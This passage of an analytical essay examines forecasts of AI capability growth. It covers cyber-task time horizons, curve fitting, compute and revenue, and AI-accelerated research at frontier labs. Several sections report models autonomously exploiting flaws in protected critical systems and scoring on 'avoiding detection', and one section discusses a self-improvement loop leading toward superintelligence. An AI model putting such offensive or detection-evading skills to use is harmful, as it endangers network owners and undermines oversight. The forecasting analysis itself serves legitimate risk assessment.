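All three forecasts proved too low within about six months. They put the horizon at 45 minutes or less in spring 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview then solved all six of AISI's tasks that take eight hours or more, on every attempt. If it would do as well on similar tasks, its horizon was more than ten times as long as the fastest forecast predicted.

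The predicted dates were even further off. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, so at the three rates, models would reach eight-hour tasks around the start of 2029, in September 2027 and in May 2027, respectively. Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, about a year before the earliest of those dates.

Some of that error may come from the measurements. Six tasks is a very small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may already have been below the trend line. If cyber tasks are like the software tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, Sonnet 4.5's horizon was also in the range where small gains in ability lengthen it quickly. But these explanations would not have helped someone who used the trend in November 2025 to decide how long they had to prepare.

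### Small errors in the rate become large errors later

Two forecasts that start from the same point move apart exponentially. If the doubling times are D₁ and D₂ months, the ratio between the two forecasts after t months is:

2^(t/D₁ − t/D₂)

A forecast that assumes a doubling time of 4 months is 2.8 times one that assumes 8 months after a year, 8 times after two years and 23 times after three. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimates of the doubling time ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0 months, but even that range produces a threefold difference after three years.

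The same thing happens in a longer forecast by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended this trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks.

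The 95% confidence interval for the yearly improvement was 0.45 to 0.67 units, so the top was about one and a half times the bottom. After three years and the conversion to task length, the interval was 2.6 to 30 weeks, with the top more than eleven times the bottom. The paper's conversion formula uses 168-hour weeks, so 17 weeks is about 2,900 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

That interval covers only uncertainty about the slope of the line. Ho and colleagues point out that the forecast ignores what drives progress, so progress could be slower than forecast if growth in computing power slows, or faster if AI-assisted research speeds up.

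### Would the data show a plateau coming?

A good fit to an exponential curve does not rule out a plateau, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same. In the standard S-curve, an ability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. Without the second term, this is ordinary exponential growth. When A is 1% of the ceiling, the second term slows growth by only 1%, and when A is 10% of the ceiling, by 10%.

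Suppose a model's horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles about every five months. The table compares unlimited growth with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Months | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.3 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 24 | 28 hours | 22 hours |
| 36 | 147 hours | 60 hours |
| 48 | 776 hours | 89 hours |

Nobody could tell the two apart after one year, and it would be hard even after two years. In Lyptus Research's study, a larger token budget more than tripled one model's horizon, so a gap of about a quarter could easily come from the test set-up.

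*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that progress will soon level off, which is what its model predicts when fitted to METR's data on software tasks. The model has one component for base models and another for reasoning. Of the three curve shapes the paper compares, the S-curve had by far the smallest errors.

The fit is weak evidence for that prediction. The paper measured errors on the same few AI models it used to fit the curves, so it didn't test how well the curves predict new results. Its model also assumes that progress will plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen". Since the paper came out in February, the best software horizon has reached about 16 hours and ECI scores have kept rising. A defender of the paper could call that another breakthrough, so the prediction is hard to test without an agreed definition of one.

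The opposite possibility is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a finite date, which no real ability can do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that such a curve could still fit very closely until the ability nears its upper limit. If that limit is thousands of times today's level, the curve could stay accurate through an enormous amount of progress before it fails.

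Epoch AI's comparison of eight kinds of curve was a fairer test because it judged each one on its predictions for later models, mainly by the error over the following six months. Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the best fit, a pair of straight lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

Those curves give similar forecasts for the next six months and completely different ones for 2030. None of the eight curves Epoch AI tried was an S-curve, so the test can't show whether a plateau is coming.

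Whether progress appears to slow also depends on the scale used. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best independently measured scores rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) estimates that the odds of success grew about 5.8-fold a year. If that continues, the score will be 99.5% in July 2027, a gain of only 2.5 points even though the odds would still be growing at the same rate.

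### How have earlier forecasts done?

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. AISI replaced its 8-month doubling time after three months, and two models beat the new estimate two months later. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the Zero Energy cyber range, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The forecast by Ho and colleagues has also been too low so far. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are 0.88 units apart on the paper's scale and 23 points apart on ECI, so the forecast rate of 0.55 units a year is about 14 ECI points a year. Starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, that rate gives a best score of about 168 in November 2026. The actual best score was 174, about five months ahead of the forecast.

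The paper had already shown how this can happen. Its team calculated that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because companies were just starting to release reasoning models. They chose that date as the hardest case, but someone forecasting at the time would not have known that.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had to revise a forecast for software tasks after only a month. According to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, the length of tasks the best models could handle rose from about 5 hours to about 12 hours in ten weeks.

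Some forecasts have been too high, so not every forecast needs raising. The *AI 2027* scenario projected an 80% horizon of four hours for software tasks by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of only about five hours at a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon would have been much shorter.

Other forecasts can no longer be checked reliably. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, sketched three paths for the length of software tasks that AI can complete: a doubling every 7 months, a doubling every 3.5 months, and a return from the faster rate to the slower one by the end of 2026. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that length. Nguyen and Fithian put the longest available tasks at about 30 hours and doubt that the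 method can easily be extended to longer ones.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every four months, AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person days in 2026 and tasks that take weeks in 2027. Evaluators may not be able to tell whether this has happened without tests of that length.

Anthropic's examples also show how much a trend depends on the choice of models. Anthropic says progress is accelerating, but the figures for the three models it names rose from 4 minutes to an hour and a half in the first year, then to 12 hours in the second. That is 22-fold growth followed by 8-fold growth, which on its own would suggest a slowdown.

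### Money and computing power

A curve doesn't show why growth would continue, so a forecaster also has to ask what is producing that growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Growth in computing power is one of the main causes of the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that if companies stopped increasing the computing power they use for training, better training methods would still add about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the total of 0.55. Their range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units. A real freeze would probably slow progress more than they estimate, because researchers also need computing power to test new methods.

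Companies pay for this computing power partly from revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026.

Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth would speed up even if neither company's did. Eightfold growth can't last long, since three years of it would multiply revenue by 512. Money is a good reason to expect larger training runs in 2027, but it gives little reason to extend the curve into the 2030s.

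### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the trend could steepen without extra computing power. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

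The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

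The estimated speed-up depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Epoch AI's cyber index, which covers public results, slightly favours this reading. With Anthropic's internal models included, the estimated speed-up is about 1.9 times. Public cyber scores may therefore not show an acceleration until months after it has begun.

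In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. If computing power and better methods each contributed half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of new methods takes nine times as much labour.

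Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times, rising to about ten once it includes the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about twelve times, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

An earlier calculation points to a smaller effect. In a July note, METR (2026) considered the case where Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, the same kind of model gives 2.8 times their previous total output. Under Cotra's assumptions, methods would then improve 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by only about a third. The two results are compatible if AI also helps with work other than coding, as METR's note allows, or if it became much more helpful between July and October.

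Most forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, though METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

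OpenAI's figures also show rapid change, but from a lower level. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the research tasks they are given that would take a person two to four hours. The share was 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), so the odds of success grew 2.9-fold in seven months. If the odds halve each time a task gets twice as long, the length of tasks agents can complete at a given success rate doubled every 4.6 months, almost the same as AISI's estimate for hacking. The match could be a coincidence, because researchers decide which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as they come to trust the agents.

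In an earlier post from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said it had met its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It added that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's capability index had risen steadily, and the company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

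In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). AI could be contributing a lot while the total pace stays the same, if other sources of progress are slowing down. The speed-up could also have started after the period the October report covered. Until Google DeepMind publishes newer measurements, the October report is better evidence than his remark.

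The largest disagreement is about whether the speed-up will compound. Better models could help researchers work faster and so produce even better models sooner. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Faster progress also works against the loop by using up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. One year of data from one company is too little to tell whether it grows quickly enough. The loop is a good reason to take forecasts of faster growth seriously, but not to assume that the steepest one is the most likely.

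### How soon would anyone notice a change?

Statistical tests can detect an acceleration quickly, but they also raise many false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two or three months. When they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

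If the chance of a real acceleration in a given period is 20%, and the method detects 90% of real accelerations, only 37% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further.

Tests of unreleased models can give earlier warning than a trend line. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical". It later gave both Astra models that rating. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The warning came more than three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results, and it was more specific than a trend line could be.

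### Forecasts for 2027

If the best models' cyber horizon keeps doubling every 4 to 8 months, it will be 2.8 to 8 times as long in December 2027 as it was a year earlier. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's general progress has doubled. If the pace of cyber progress also doubled, the 4.7-month doubling time would fall to about 2.4 months and the horizon would grow about 34-fold that year. A plateau is also possible, but nothing in the recent cyber data suggests that one has started.

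The gains won't be the same for every skill. On Irregular's skill tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both network attacks and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for avoiding detection barely changed. An average of the three would show steady improvement and hide the lack of progress on avoiding detection, the most important skill when someone is watching the network.

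The spread of existing abilities is easier to predict than the arrival of new ones. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 about four months after its release. If that lag holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra should appear in the first half of 2027 or soon after. This forecast doesn't depend on closed models improving further.

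No comparable forecast is possible for defended networks. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how its results would carry over to defended, real-world systems. It is adding active defences to its cyber ranges, but it will need results from several generations of models before it can estimate a trend.
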